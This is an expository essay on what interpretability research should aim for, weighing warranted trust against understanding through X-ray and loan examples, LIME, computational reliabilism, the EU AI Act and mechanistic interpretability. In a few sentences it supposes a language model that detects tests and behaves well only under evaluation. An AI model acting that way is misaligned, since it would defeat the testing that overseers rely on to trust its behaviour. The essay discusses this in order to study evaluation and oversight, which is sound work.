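# Trust or understanding: what interpretability research should aim for

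## What it means for an AI system to be trusted, trustworthy and understood

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour or inner workings of AI models intelligible to people. It ranges from highlighting the words that led a filter to mark an email as spam to tracing the arithmetic inside a large language model. Researchers usually justify it by saying that it should let people trust AI systems that deserve trust, and understand how AI systems work. They often present these two aims together, and progress on one sometimes advances the other. But an explanation can make people more confident in a system that doesn't merit confidence, and a system can be dependable even if nobody knows how it works. Researchers who agree that interpretability matters therefore still disagree about what it should achieve. Some would drop both aims and judge the work only by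 whether it helps with particular tasks.

### One diagnosis

An AI model classifies a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia, and the software highlights the patch of lung that supposedly counted most towards that output. A doctor looks at the patch, finds it plausible and starts treatment.

The doctor trusts the model, meaning that she believes it gets diagnoses like this one right and accepts the risk to the patient if it does not. The model's trustworthiness depends on how accurate it is on X-rays of this kind, not on her opinion of it. Understanding the model is separate from both, and requires her to know what the output depends on well enough to predict how it would change if, say, the scan came from a different machine or the patient had an old scar on the lung.

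A model can be trusted, trustworthy or understood without being either of the other two. Suppose the colouring program is faulty and highlights whichever patch looks most like diseased tissue, no matter what the model used. Suppose too that the model's output really depends on a mark that the ward's portable X-ray machine leaves in the corner of the film, because in the training data staff had X-rayed the sickest patients in bed. The doctor sees a sensible patch and trusts the model, unaware that it relies on the mark and will fail at the next hospital. A model can also be trustworthy without being trusted or understood. It might have an excellent record over many years and many hospitals while no one can say how it works, and a doctor who has never seen the record might ignore the model.

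It is less obvious that a system can be understood without being trusted or trustworthy, but Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a real example. Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a model that estimated patients' risk of dying from pneumonia, and it gave those who also had asthma a lower risk than the rest. The pattern was real because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, and more of them survived. People could see what the model's output depended on and why. But a hospital that used the model to decide who most urgently needed care would have given asthmatic patients less of the treatment that had kept them alive.

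The asthma model might predict deaths under existing care quite reliably and still be dangerous as a guide to which patients can wait. So it makes little sense to call a system trustworthy without saying for what. Some of the literature uses "contract" to mean a particular commitment that people trust a system to keep, such as being accurate on a given kind of case. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that the trust would fall if the system got worse.

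Researchers use "trustworthiness" to mean both an objective attribute of a system and a person's perception of it, as Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, the psychologists Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish actual trustworthiness, perceived trustworthiness, the attitude of trust, and trusting behaviour. People form their impressions of a system from limited cues, so engineers can make a system reliable but cannot ensure that people will trust it. People's attitudes also do not always match their behaviour. Some report that they trust an AI system but then do not use it. In one cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues cite, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but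 shifted their judgements about equally after advice from either. Researchers therefore cannot tell what people will do with a system's output just by asking how much they trust it.

Some philosophers argue that people cannot trust an AI system and can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. On this view, which Everett and colleagues also report, genuine trust requires a partner capable of good will or of responding to norms. The objection matters little for interpretability. Here, "trust" means only a doctor's expectation that a model will be accurate and her acceptance of the risk, and that expectation can be right or mistaken whether or not the model has motives.

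### A calculation that nobody wrote

Most of the models in question are neural networks, which are long calculations. Software turns the input, such as the pixels of an X-ray or the words of a question, into a list of numbers. It multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products in many combinations, and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The results of each round, called activations, go through the same steps again with a new set of weights. After dozens of rounds, the last numbers give the output, such as the probability of pneumonia or of each possible next word.

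The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them without a programmer choosing their values. The program runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs were from the desired ones, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until the outputs are good. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

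The builders can print out every weight and record every activation, but the numbers aren't labelled by function. In ordinary software, a programmer wrote each line to do some job, and another programmer can read it. Training may have produced something in the X-ray network that works like a test for an enlarged heart, but finding it takes research, because it may be spread over a great many weights that each also take part in other jobs.

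Lipton distinguishes three things that "reading off" a model could mean. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its entire calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has a plain meaning of its own, as when one branch of a decision tree tests for blood pressure above 150. It is algorithmically transparent if there are guarantees about the training procedure, for instance that it always arrives at the same solution. Large neural networks have none of these properties. Simple kinds of model also lose them as they grow, and a weighted sum with thousands of terms may be harder to hold in mind than a compact network. Lipton adds that humans lack these properties too. Patients trust doctors without knowing how doctors' brains work, and the reasons a doctor gives are unlikely to describe the brain's mechanisms.

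### Kinds of explanation

Researchers have several ways to interpret such a calculation. Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input, such as a word or a patch of pixels, pushed the output in a given direction; the coloured patch on the X-ray is an example. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a language model produces before its answer, which a reader may take as an account of how the model reached it. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property, such as whether a text is in French, from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hope that people can name each feature. A circuit is a set of components inside the network, and the connections between them, that together perform one recognisable part of the computation.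 Work with sparse autoencoders and circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's computations from its weights and activations.

All of these are explanations in a broad sense, because somebody shows them to a person as an account of why a model gave an output, whether or not the account is accurate. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes the computation behind the output. A faithful explanation isn't necessarily helpful. A complete printout of the weights, for example, would be perfectly faithful but no use to the doctor. A program that showed her similar past cases might help her a good deal, as Lipton notes of explanations by example, while revealing little about how the model works.

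### Counting accepted answers

Counting people's decisions with and without an explanation can partly show whether it helps. In an invented example, an AI system answers 100 yes/no cases and gets 80 right. One group of people sees only the answers, and another also sees explanations. Each person accepts or rejects each answer. Rejecting an answer means giving the opposite one, so a person who rejects a wrong answer ends up right, and one who rejects a right answer ends up wrong.

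| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 18 |
| All answers accepted (of 100) | 70 | 88 |
| Errors caught (of 20) | 10 | 2 |
| Final answers right (of 100) | 70 | 72 |

In the example, reliance, meaning how often people act on the system's output, rose from 70 cases to 88. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines over-reliance as accepting a wrong output and under-reliance as not accepting a right one. Under-reliance halved, from 25% of the right outputs to 12.5%, while over-reliance rose from 50% of the wrong outputs to 90%.

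With explanations, people could no longer tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, yet their accuracy rose by two cases. A reader who saw only the accuracy figures would conclude that the explanations had helped a little. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, called discrimination, is measured by the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Without explanations the gap was 25 percentage points (75% against 50%), and with them it was slightly below zero (87.5% against 90%). People without explanations accepted 70 answers and were right on eight more cases than the 62 expected from accepting 70 at random. People with explanations accepted 88 and were right on one fewer case than the roughly 73 expected from accepting 88 at random. Accuracy still rose because accepting more answers from a system that is usually right increases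 accuracy even when people don't check them.

Neither group did as well as the AI system alone, which scores 80, so neither achieved complementary performance, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. People beat the system only if the errors they catch outnumber the right answers they reject, because each error caught adds a case to the score and each right answer rejected loses one. The group without explanations caught 10 errors and rejected 20 right answers, while the group with explanations caught 2 and rejected 10.

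The same problem arises with real AI systems. In many tasks these systems outperform people, and Vasconcelos and colleagues observe that when explanations improve results there, it is unclear whether people understand the system's capabilities better or take the explanation as a signal to trust it blindly. Overall accuracy also treats every mistake as equally serious. If the doctor is there mainly to catch the model's errors, a fall from ten caught to two matters more than a gain of two in overall accuracy.

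### Two papers from 2016

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) worried that people will not use a model or prediction they do not trust. They distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. To help people judge both from explanations, they offered LIME, a feature attribution method that works on any classifier because it does not depend on the classifier's internals.

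To explain how a model classified a piece of text, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words removed, runs the model on each copy and records how the output changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original text most heavily and giving weight to only a limited number of words. Those words and their weights are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model that minimises L + Ω, where L measures how poorly the simple model approximates the original model near this input, and Ω measures how complicated the simple model is. The explanation holds only near that input. If the original model behaves too irregularly even there, a faithful explanation of this form may not exist.

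Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees that sneezing and headache supported a model's prediction of flu, while the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can check this against medical knowledge. They also tested a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of the held-out messages right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The 94% score was therefore a poor guide to how the classifier would perform on text from other sources.

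In that example, the explanation lowered trust in a model that deserved less than its score suggested, which is what an advocate of warranted trust would want. But the same paper also mentions, in favour of explanations, that they can increase people's acceptance of film recommendations and other automated systems. More acceptance is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. Ribeiro and colleagues make their case only for explanations that are faithful and intelligible, but a measure of acceptance cannot show whether explanations meet those conditions.

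Lipton examined the field's motives in the same year and found them "diverse and occasionally discordant". Besides trust, researchers hoped that interpretability would suggest causes in the world, help models work in new conditions, inform people who make decisions, and show whether decisions were fair. On Lipton's reading, each of these hopes concerns something people care about that accuracy on test data doesn't capture. Trust was hard to define. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, a good enough test score is sufficient and interpretability adds nothing. Trust could also mean feeling at ease with a model, but then understanding the model might produce that feeling and serve no other purpose.

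Lipton also asks which cases a model gets right. If it errs only where people would err too, handing decisions over to it adds no errors. If it errs on cases that people find easy, a human supervisor is useful. In the worked example, the doctor's value therefore depends on whether a doctor could spot the system's 20 errors.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes parts of this dispute a matter of law. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 13 in the European Commission's consolidated text requires enough transparency for deployers, the organisations that use a system, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. Staying aware of the bias is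 less demanding than catching errors, and *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but these need not include how the model computes its output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 from August 2026 because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in products under Annex I, which include medical devices. Most systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Article 86 still applies from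 2 August 2026, but it covers only Annex III systems, and the rules for classifying those as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so its reach until then is unclear. The doctor's X-ray software would normally fall under Annex I as a medical device, so a patient whom it helped to misdiagnose would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

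## The case for aiming at warranted trust

A patient may have no right to an explanation of her doctor's X-ray software, but she still depends on the doctor having a good reason to trust it. Most people affected by AI systems will never trace a circuit or read a list of attribution scores, and neither will many of the doctors, loan officers and managers who act on the outputs. Confidence that rises for a good model and falls for a bad one would protect them. On this view, interpretability research should aim at warranted trust, and an explanation that makes people more confident in every system, good or bad, has failed. A well-designed test that ties trust to quality as firmly as an explanation does would serve the purpose equally well.

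### Trust needs a risk and a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues give the fullest account of warranted trust in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They begin with trust between people, which sociologists describe as believing that someone will act in your interest while accepting that they could harm you. People trust one another because it lets them plan around each other's behaviour without being certain of it.

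Trust in an AI system likewise requires risk. A loan officer who acts on a model's credit score trusts it only if she thinks the borrower could default and would mind if that happened. If she had proof of whether the borrower would default, she would not need to trust the model. A University of Cambridge text on trust makes the same point about guarantees in general. This condition rules out a good deal of evidence. An experiment that asks volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues looked at the seven datasets in ERASER, a collection that researchers use to compare explanation methods for language. They considered whether each task took a person real effort and whether a wrong answer would have any bad consequence. Only two or three qualified, including one that involves reading clinical trial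 reports to find out whether a treatment worked.

Jacovi and colleagues also argue that all trust in AI is trust in a contract, and that nobody can sensibly discuss it until the contract is explicit. Accuracy is one contract, and protecting private data and treating racial groups equally are others. Even "accuracy" is often too vague. Suppose a model that approves or refuses loans is right 50% of the time. An explanation then reveals that it is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, with each group making up half the total. The model hasn't changed, but the loan officer can now trust its recommendations for salaried applicants and reverse them for self-employed ones. On this account, trusting a model to be correct means having access to the pattern that separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

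Trust that a model will keep a contract is warranted only if the model's ability to keep the contract causes that trust. Jacovi and colleagues give an example of unwarranted trust in which a user trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both polished interfaces and accurate models, so the interface is a rough sign of accuracy. But if engineers made the model worse and left the interface alone, the user would still trust it. The trust is therefore unwarranted even while the model is accurate. Ghassemi and colleagues, whose 2018 work Jacovi and colleagues cite, describe a case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

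This causal definition is stricter than ordinary philosophical usage. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "warranted" trust can mean trust that is justified, well-grounded or plausible. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) reports that international experts agreed medicine should promote only warranted trust in AI, and it uses "warranted" in a similarly loose sense. The causal definition has the advantage that an experiment can check whether trust meets it.

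Aiming at warranted trust also changes what explanations are for. Researchers commonly write that explanations should increase users' trust. Jacovi and colleagues propose instead that explanations should make a system more trustworthy, increase trust in a trustworthy system, or increase distrust in an untrustworthy one, always with respect to a stated contract. Distrust here means believing that the system cannot fulfill the contract and therefore refusing to depend on it, which is different from having no opinion. LIME gave people a reason for distrust by showing that the atheism classifier relied on the word "Posting". Distrust can even make a flawed model usable, because people who know which contracts it can't fulfill can still use it for the others.

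### Seeing the reasoning or seeing the results

People can acquire warranted trust from a model's behaviour or from its reasoning, and Jacovi and colleagues call the second kind intrinsic. To gain intrinsic trust, a person has to understand how the model actually reached its output, and that reasoning has to match her existing view of good reasoning. The doctor would need to learn that the pneumonia output depends on the state of the lung, and to know that it should. If the software pointed at the lung when the model had used the mark in the corner of the film, she would gain no intrinsic trust, because she would have misunderstood the model's reasoning. A layperson might follow every branch of a small decision tree for the same task and still gain none, because he wouldn't know which branches a good diagnostician would use. The prior view can be coarse, though. Someone who knows nothing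 about a text classifier's subject can still be sure that its answer shouldn't depend on the number of commas.

Trust is extrinsic if it comes from how the model behaves, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. It requires a trustworthy model and a trustworthy evaluation, meaning one that only a model able to keep the contract could pass. Jacovi and colleagues describe three ways to evaluate a model. An expert can examine the model and vouch for it, but then other people's trust depends partly on trusting the expert. Users can rely on the model's record since deployment, which consists of real cases, though nobody controls which cases turn up and the right answers may never become known. Developers can also use a test set with known answers. A test set rarely resembles everyday use, but its designers can make it test one contract, for instance by checking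 whether the model does equally well on large groups of people of different races.

All this evidence depends on the recorded answers being right, the cases being representative, the world not changing much afterwards, and the score measuring the contract itself. Such a score can be hard to find. Fairness, for example, has several formal measures, each of which captures part of what people mean by the word, and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

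### Testing whether trust is warranted

The causal definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, change how trustworthy it is, and measure the trust again. They might handicap the model, improve its predictions, or replace it with an oracle that is always right. A larger change in trust means that more of the original trust was warranted.

In an invented example, an X-ray model gets 80 of every 100 films right, and engineers then damage it so that it gets only 50 right. Three doctors estimate, before and after the damage, how many of the next 100 films the model will get right.

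| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films the model gets right (of 100) | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Estimate by a doctor who goes by the interface | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Estimate by a doctor who keeps count of the results | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Estimate by an optimist who keeps count of the results | 99 | 69 | −30 |

The doctor who goes by the interface started with the right estimate, but only by luck, and the test exposes this. The optimist gets full marks even though both estimates are 19 films too high. Ferrario and Loi make the general point in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022) that a causal link between trustworthiness and trust does not justify any particular level of trust. Automation researchers call trust "calibrated" when its level matches what the system can do. Jacovi and colleagues treat warranted and calibrated trust as equivalent, but under their causal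 definition the optimist's trust is warranted even though it is badly calibrated. An experimenter should therefore report the remaining gap between trust and what the system can do, as well as the change in trust.

Even the doctor with perfect estimates may be unable to say which 50 films the damaged model will get wrong. To test this, the experimenter would have to measure her trust film by film, or at least for narrower contracts such as accuracy on films from the portable machine. The kind of damage also matters, because doctors who notice a fall from 80 to 50 may miss a model that has become unreliable only on one rare condition.

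The test does offer a way to judge explanations. The doctors can respond to the damage only if something reveals it, whether a tally of results or an explanation. Suppose one group sees explanations and another does not. If trust falls further in the group that sees them, the explanations have helped tie trust to quality. If trust stays high in both groups, or stays higher in the group with explanations, they have not.

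### Whether reliability is enough

The definition of warranted trust does not favour intrinsic trust. If good evaluations are available, people can have all the warranted trust they need in a model that nobody can interpret, so aiming at warranted trust gives little reason to do interpretability research. Some philosophers think this is roughly the current situation.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed a theory called computational reliabilism for computer simulations, which run through too many steps for a person to check. They argue that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it yields true results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good espresso raises the chance that the next one will be good if a reliable machine made it, but not if an unreliable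 machine made it by luck.

Durán and Formanek draw their evidence for reliability from four sources. The first is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements of the world. The second is robustness analysis, which compares models built in different ways. For example, two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other whole populations, agreed closely on when it would peak. They differed by 5% to 10% in how many people it would reach, and the researchers traced the difference to a known simplification in the population model. The third source is the past successes and failures of the techniques involved, and the fourth is expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own. They require each source to be reliable too, and admit that they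 cannot say where this chain of requirements ends.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and insists that reliability takes more than a good score. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on over 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminals and non-criminals, and it scored about 95%. When they assigned the labels at random, the score fell to 48%, which suggests that the network had found some real regularity in the photographs. Durán still denies that its output could justify believing that someone is a criminal, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and on contested ideas about society and psychology, and the network had no connection to any of these. Besides technical performance, Durán therefore looks for evidence that a system embodies sound knowledge of its subject, and that other researchers have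 debated it and replicated its results. Durán concedes in a note that an advocate of explanations could also use the example, by arguing that the network was ignoring the scientifically relevant aspects of the pictures.

The philosopher Alex John London reaches a similar conclusion from medicine. As *Putting explainable AI in context* recounts his argument, medical knowledge of causes is so often incomplete that carefully testing whether something works matters more than explaining how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and why lithium steadies mood remains uncertain after half a century of use. Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. Intrinsic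 trust carries a similar risk, because those surgeons would have approved of a model that reasoned as they did.

For cases like the asthma model, London proposes restricting each system to the tasks on which testing has established its accuracy. That would have kept the model from being used to decide who could wait for treatment. But someone has to notice that two tasks differ before asking for a separate test, and in this case people noticed because they could see what the model's output depended on. *Putting explainable AI in context* reports that other critics answer London by arguing that an interpretable model could always replace the opaque one, which would remove the need to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

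The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who writes about public institutions, gives a reason to put the system's quality first. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill calls for "trustworthiness before trust". *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, and that measuring trust doesn't show whether they have. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists, but neither figure is evidence of how truthful the profession is. That evidence is harder to get because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. Audit is worthwhile only if it can reveal both trustworthiness and untrustworthiness.

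The advice for AI developers would be to improve and test their systems and let trust follow. O'Neill adds that people need information they can use to decide whom to trust, which a bare pass mark would not give them. Polls generally reported falling trust during the decades when institutions built ever more elaborate systems of accountability. She suspects that one cause was information that ordinary people could not use in this way. A technical evaluation that only its authors can assess may have the same defect, and so may a technical explanation.

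*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* (2026) extends the comparison with people by noting that employers put people in high-stakes jobs after judging their behaviour, without scanning their brains. The paper also reports a pilot experiment on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small language model, that compared predictions from a probe of the model's activations with predictions from its behaviour. On unfamiliar kinds of data, the probe did no better than chance, with an error score of 0.501, while the behavioural features scored 0.104 (lower is better). The experiment tested only one probe on one small model, so it cannot settle much, but it shows that evidence from inside a model can fail on new data, just as a test score can.

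The comparison with employees leaves out the safeguards that surround them. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that an organisation can question and sanction a colleague who approves a change, and that the colleague has professional and legal duties. Review procedures also developed to match the pace of human work. Software agents have none of this unless somebody builds it around them. A hospital that trusts a surgeon without inspecting her brain relies on more than her record, and some of what it relies on is missing for a model.

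### The next case

*From understanding to justifying*, which applies computational reliabilism to forensic evidence, describes the theory as tolerating occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. A defendant would want to know whether the output in her own trial is one of those errors, and a doctor would want to know the same about the output for her patient. Neither can learn this from the algorithm's overall reliability.

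In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) use this worry to argue for looking inside the model. Two models can both score 95% on a medical benchmark even if one relied heavily on shortcuts and the other did not, so the score does not distinguish them. The doctor also can't settle the matter by checking how the model did on cases like her patient's. Which past cases are relevantly similar depends on the causes of the disease, and she consulted the model because the case was puzzling and she didn't know those causes. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that only something that persists inside the model from case to case can support trust in its answer to a new one.

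Even when it is obvious which cases are similar, there may be too few of them. If a model has been right on all *n* independent cases of some kind, its failure rate on such cases could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. Thirty correct answers out of thirty on a rare condition are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 10%, and lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no errors.

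This calculation also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The X-ray model that used the portable machine's mark could be right thousands of times at one hospital and fail at the next. Durán gives the real example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for diagnosing cancer and recommending treatment. It had success in the United States, although reports found that many of the claims for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to what local doctors thought best. Similarly, a language model that can detect tests could behave well in them and differently elsewhere.

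A reliabilist can answer that something persists inside the model whether or not anyone looks at it, and that a good record is evidence of it, just as past patients' recoveries are evidence about a drug with an unknown mechanism. Durán defines reliability as a propensity to produce true outputs, for which the record is only evidence. This answer seems right for routine cases. If a hospital has thousands of recent, checked results from its own machines, an explanation adds little to the grounds for trusting the model on the next ordinary film. Queloz and Beckmann's argument has more force where the record is thin or conditions have changed, because evidence about the model's reasoning could then supply grounds for trust that testing cannot. That evidence would have to concern the model's real reasoning, since an unfaithful explanation would make the doctor more confident without improving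 the grounds for trust.

### Trust as less checking

The doctors' estimates in the three-step test were only reports of an attitude, and the trust people report often doesn't match what they do. Ferrario and Loi tie trust to something observable by saying that a person trusts a system to the extent that she relies on it without monitoring it. Ideally, she monitors it less because she justifiably believes it is trustworthy, and its trustworthiness caused that belief. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) uses a closely related account to answer the objection that people can only rely on AI systems, not trust them.

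Ferrario and Loi imagine several physicians using the same diagnostic system. One has worked with it many times, knows its error patterns and rarely checks it. A more cautious colleague also believes it does what its makers promise, but only if a skilled person catches its obvious mistakes, and so checks it carefully. An enthusiast hardly checks it because colleagues praised it or it is easy to use. A newcomer who has not yet formed a view of it checks everything. Only the physician who knows its error patterns has the trust Ferrario and Loi describe as ideal, though a patient might still prefer the cautious colleague.

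In Ferrario and Loi's main example, a dermatologist and an AI system disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The system is on average more accurate than dermatologists of similar experience. The dermatologist calls up an explanation, sees that the pixels that counted most are far from the lesion, and overrules the system. The explanation helped the dermatologist monitor the system, but it did not make the system more reliable or give the dermatologist a reason to check less next time. Ferrario and Loi conclude that explanations used in this way do not support the user's trust in the AI, but that they can support the patient's trust in the dermatologist and the system as a pair, because the pair is more reliable if the dermatologist overrules the system at the right moments. The public can therefore trust AI only if it can trust some users not to trust the AI completely. The example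 assumes that the system used the highlighted pixels. If the highlighting were faulty, the dermatologist would have had no good reason to overrule a system that is on average more accurate.

For human overseers of the kind Article 14 of the AI Act requires, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones is therefore a better measure of success than trust in the system. If explanations lead a clinician to check the system's outputs less when the system has not improved, she is a weaker safeguard, and her patients have less reason to trust her and the system together.

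Ferrario and Loi also consider whether explanations might earn the user's trust by helping developers find faults before release. They reply that once the faults are fixed, testing can establish reliability on its own, and that a model that has succeeded on many varied cases deserves more trust than an explainable one that has had only limited testing. This reply assumes that the tests resemble actual use, which is doubtful for unfamiliar cases. They are more hopeful about explanations as a basis for trusting a physician and a system working as a pair, partly because nobody has much test data on any particular pair. Without such data, they accept explainability as a substitute for evidence that the pair is reliable. But seeing an explanation does not necessarily help a physician decide better, and Ferrario and Loi, who argue from first principles, call for experiments to find out whether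 it does.

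## The case for aiming at understanding

Ferrario and Loi accept an explanation in place of test results that are not yet available. People who want interpretability research to aim at understanding expect that adequate test results will never exist for some of the most important cases. An AI system can meet far more situations than anyone can test, and a capable model might behave well in tests for reasons that stop applying afterwards. Developers would then need to know what the model's behaviour depends on, and that knowledge would be worth having even if it made them trust the model less.

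### Grasping what depends on what

Understanding why something happened differs from understanding a whole subject. Beisbart and Räz (2022) suggest in *Philosophy of science at sea* that interpretability may chiefly concern the second kind of understanding. A doctor might understand why the X-ray model labelled one film as pneumonia without understanding the model. If she understood the model, she could answer many kinds of questions about it, including questions about films she has not seen.

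Knowing a true statement about the model is not enough to understand it. A doctor could repeat that the model relies on the mark in the corner and still not know what it would do with a film whose corner had been cropped. Philosophers often say that such a doctor lacks a grasp of what depends on what. On a common account of causes, the output depends on the mark if changing only the mark would change the output. Someone who grasps this dependence can work out what would happen under changes that nobody has made yet.

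The philosopher Henk de Regt puts more weight on skill. As Beisbart and Räz describe his view, understanding a theory includes being able to anticipate its consequences without a full derivation. A physicist, for example, knows that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure before writing down an equation. The podcast interview *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (Brain Inspired) contrasts this skill with the private sense of something clicking and with collecting more facts. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) also defines understanding through human abilities, which experimenters can test, partly because the concept is otherwise hard to target.

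To predict how the X-ray model's output would change, the doctor must grasp what depends on what and have the skill to use that knowledge. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. A pupil who knows Newton's laws understands why things fall, but a physicist who knows relativity understands it better.

### From single outputs to whole systems

Most explanation methods deal with one output at a time. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, call this a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers look for the best method for each audience and question. They grant that it has had successes. LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, and other methods can show a rejected loan applicant which changes to her application would have led to approval. But they argue that researchers cannot learn how the system works as a whole,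 or how it will behave in new settings, by collecting such explanations.

Kästner and Crook want an account of a system's functional organisation, meaning the parts that matter to its behaviour and how those parts work together. The architecture that programmers specified doesn't reveal this organisation, because the relevant parts emerged in training. They recommend studying a large network much as biologists study an organism. Researchers would look for recurring patterns, divide an ability into smaller tasks, locate the parts that perform each task, and interfere with those parts to see whether behaviour changes as expected.

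One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this. An attribution method could highlight the label, but that would not explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook ask what would happen if an airport used a system with a similar weakness to scan for weapons.

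Anyone who thinks to try it can demonstrate CLIP's fault with a pen and an apple. Knowing about the neurons gives people a reason to try it and to expect the same failure with other words and objects. Kästner and Crook consider such knowledge a necessary complement to testing because there are too many possible inputs to test them all. They also read Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring human overseers to have it. That reading seems too strong, because an overseer could learn about a system's capacities and limitations from a good list of its known failures.

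### Getting the steps right

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a condition that an explanation must meet to give understanding of a network. They start from the idea that if a network has learned to handle new cases, it contains structure that already implicitly explains its outputs. The researcher's job is to extract that explanation.

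*The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in which someone asks a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Inside the network, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". A rival explanation might be that the model memorised the whole question and its answer. Both explanations are behaviourally faithful on this question, meaning that they give the same output as the model, "Austin". Only the explanation that includes the Texas step is explanatorily faithful. If that explanation is correct, replacing the "Texas" feature with one for California should change the answer to Sacramento.

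Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the stricter kind of faithfulness by comparing intermediate results. An explanation can be treated as a program that runs on each input in some set *D*. At the stage corresponding to layer *i* of the network, the program produces a result *s*ᵢ, and the network has activations *x*ᵢ. The explanation is explanatorily faithful on *D* to the extent that *s*ᵢ matches *x*ᵢ at every layer. Because this definition depends on *D*, an explanation that is faithful on geography questions may not be faithful on poetry.

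They also set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents something, such as Texas. The pattern must carry information about Texas, the model must use that information, and inserting the pattern where it doesn't belong must make the model more likely to act as if the text were about Texas. A probe that reads "Texas" from the activations shows only that the pattern meets the first condition.

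A perfect copy of a network would match it at every layer but explain nothing. So Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress what they explain into something a person can follow. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is compressed but people can't understand its contents by reading it. They assume that people can understand the important parts of a network's computation, which they call a conjecture and do not try to prove. Their account also covers only the network, so someone could understand an AI agent's network well and still fail to predict what the agent does when it searches the web, runs programs and consults other models.

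### Explanations that are partly false

LIME cannot meet this standard. Its weighted sum of words works nothing like a neural network, and even close to the original input it sometimes gives a different answer from the network's. Critics say such explanations give people a false impression of understanding. Sullivan (2024) reports in *SIDEs* that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would stop using opaque models altogether in high-stakes cases because explanations of them "must be wrong".

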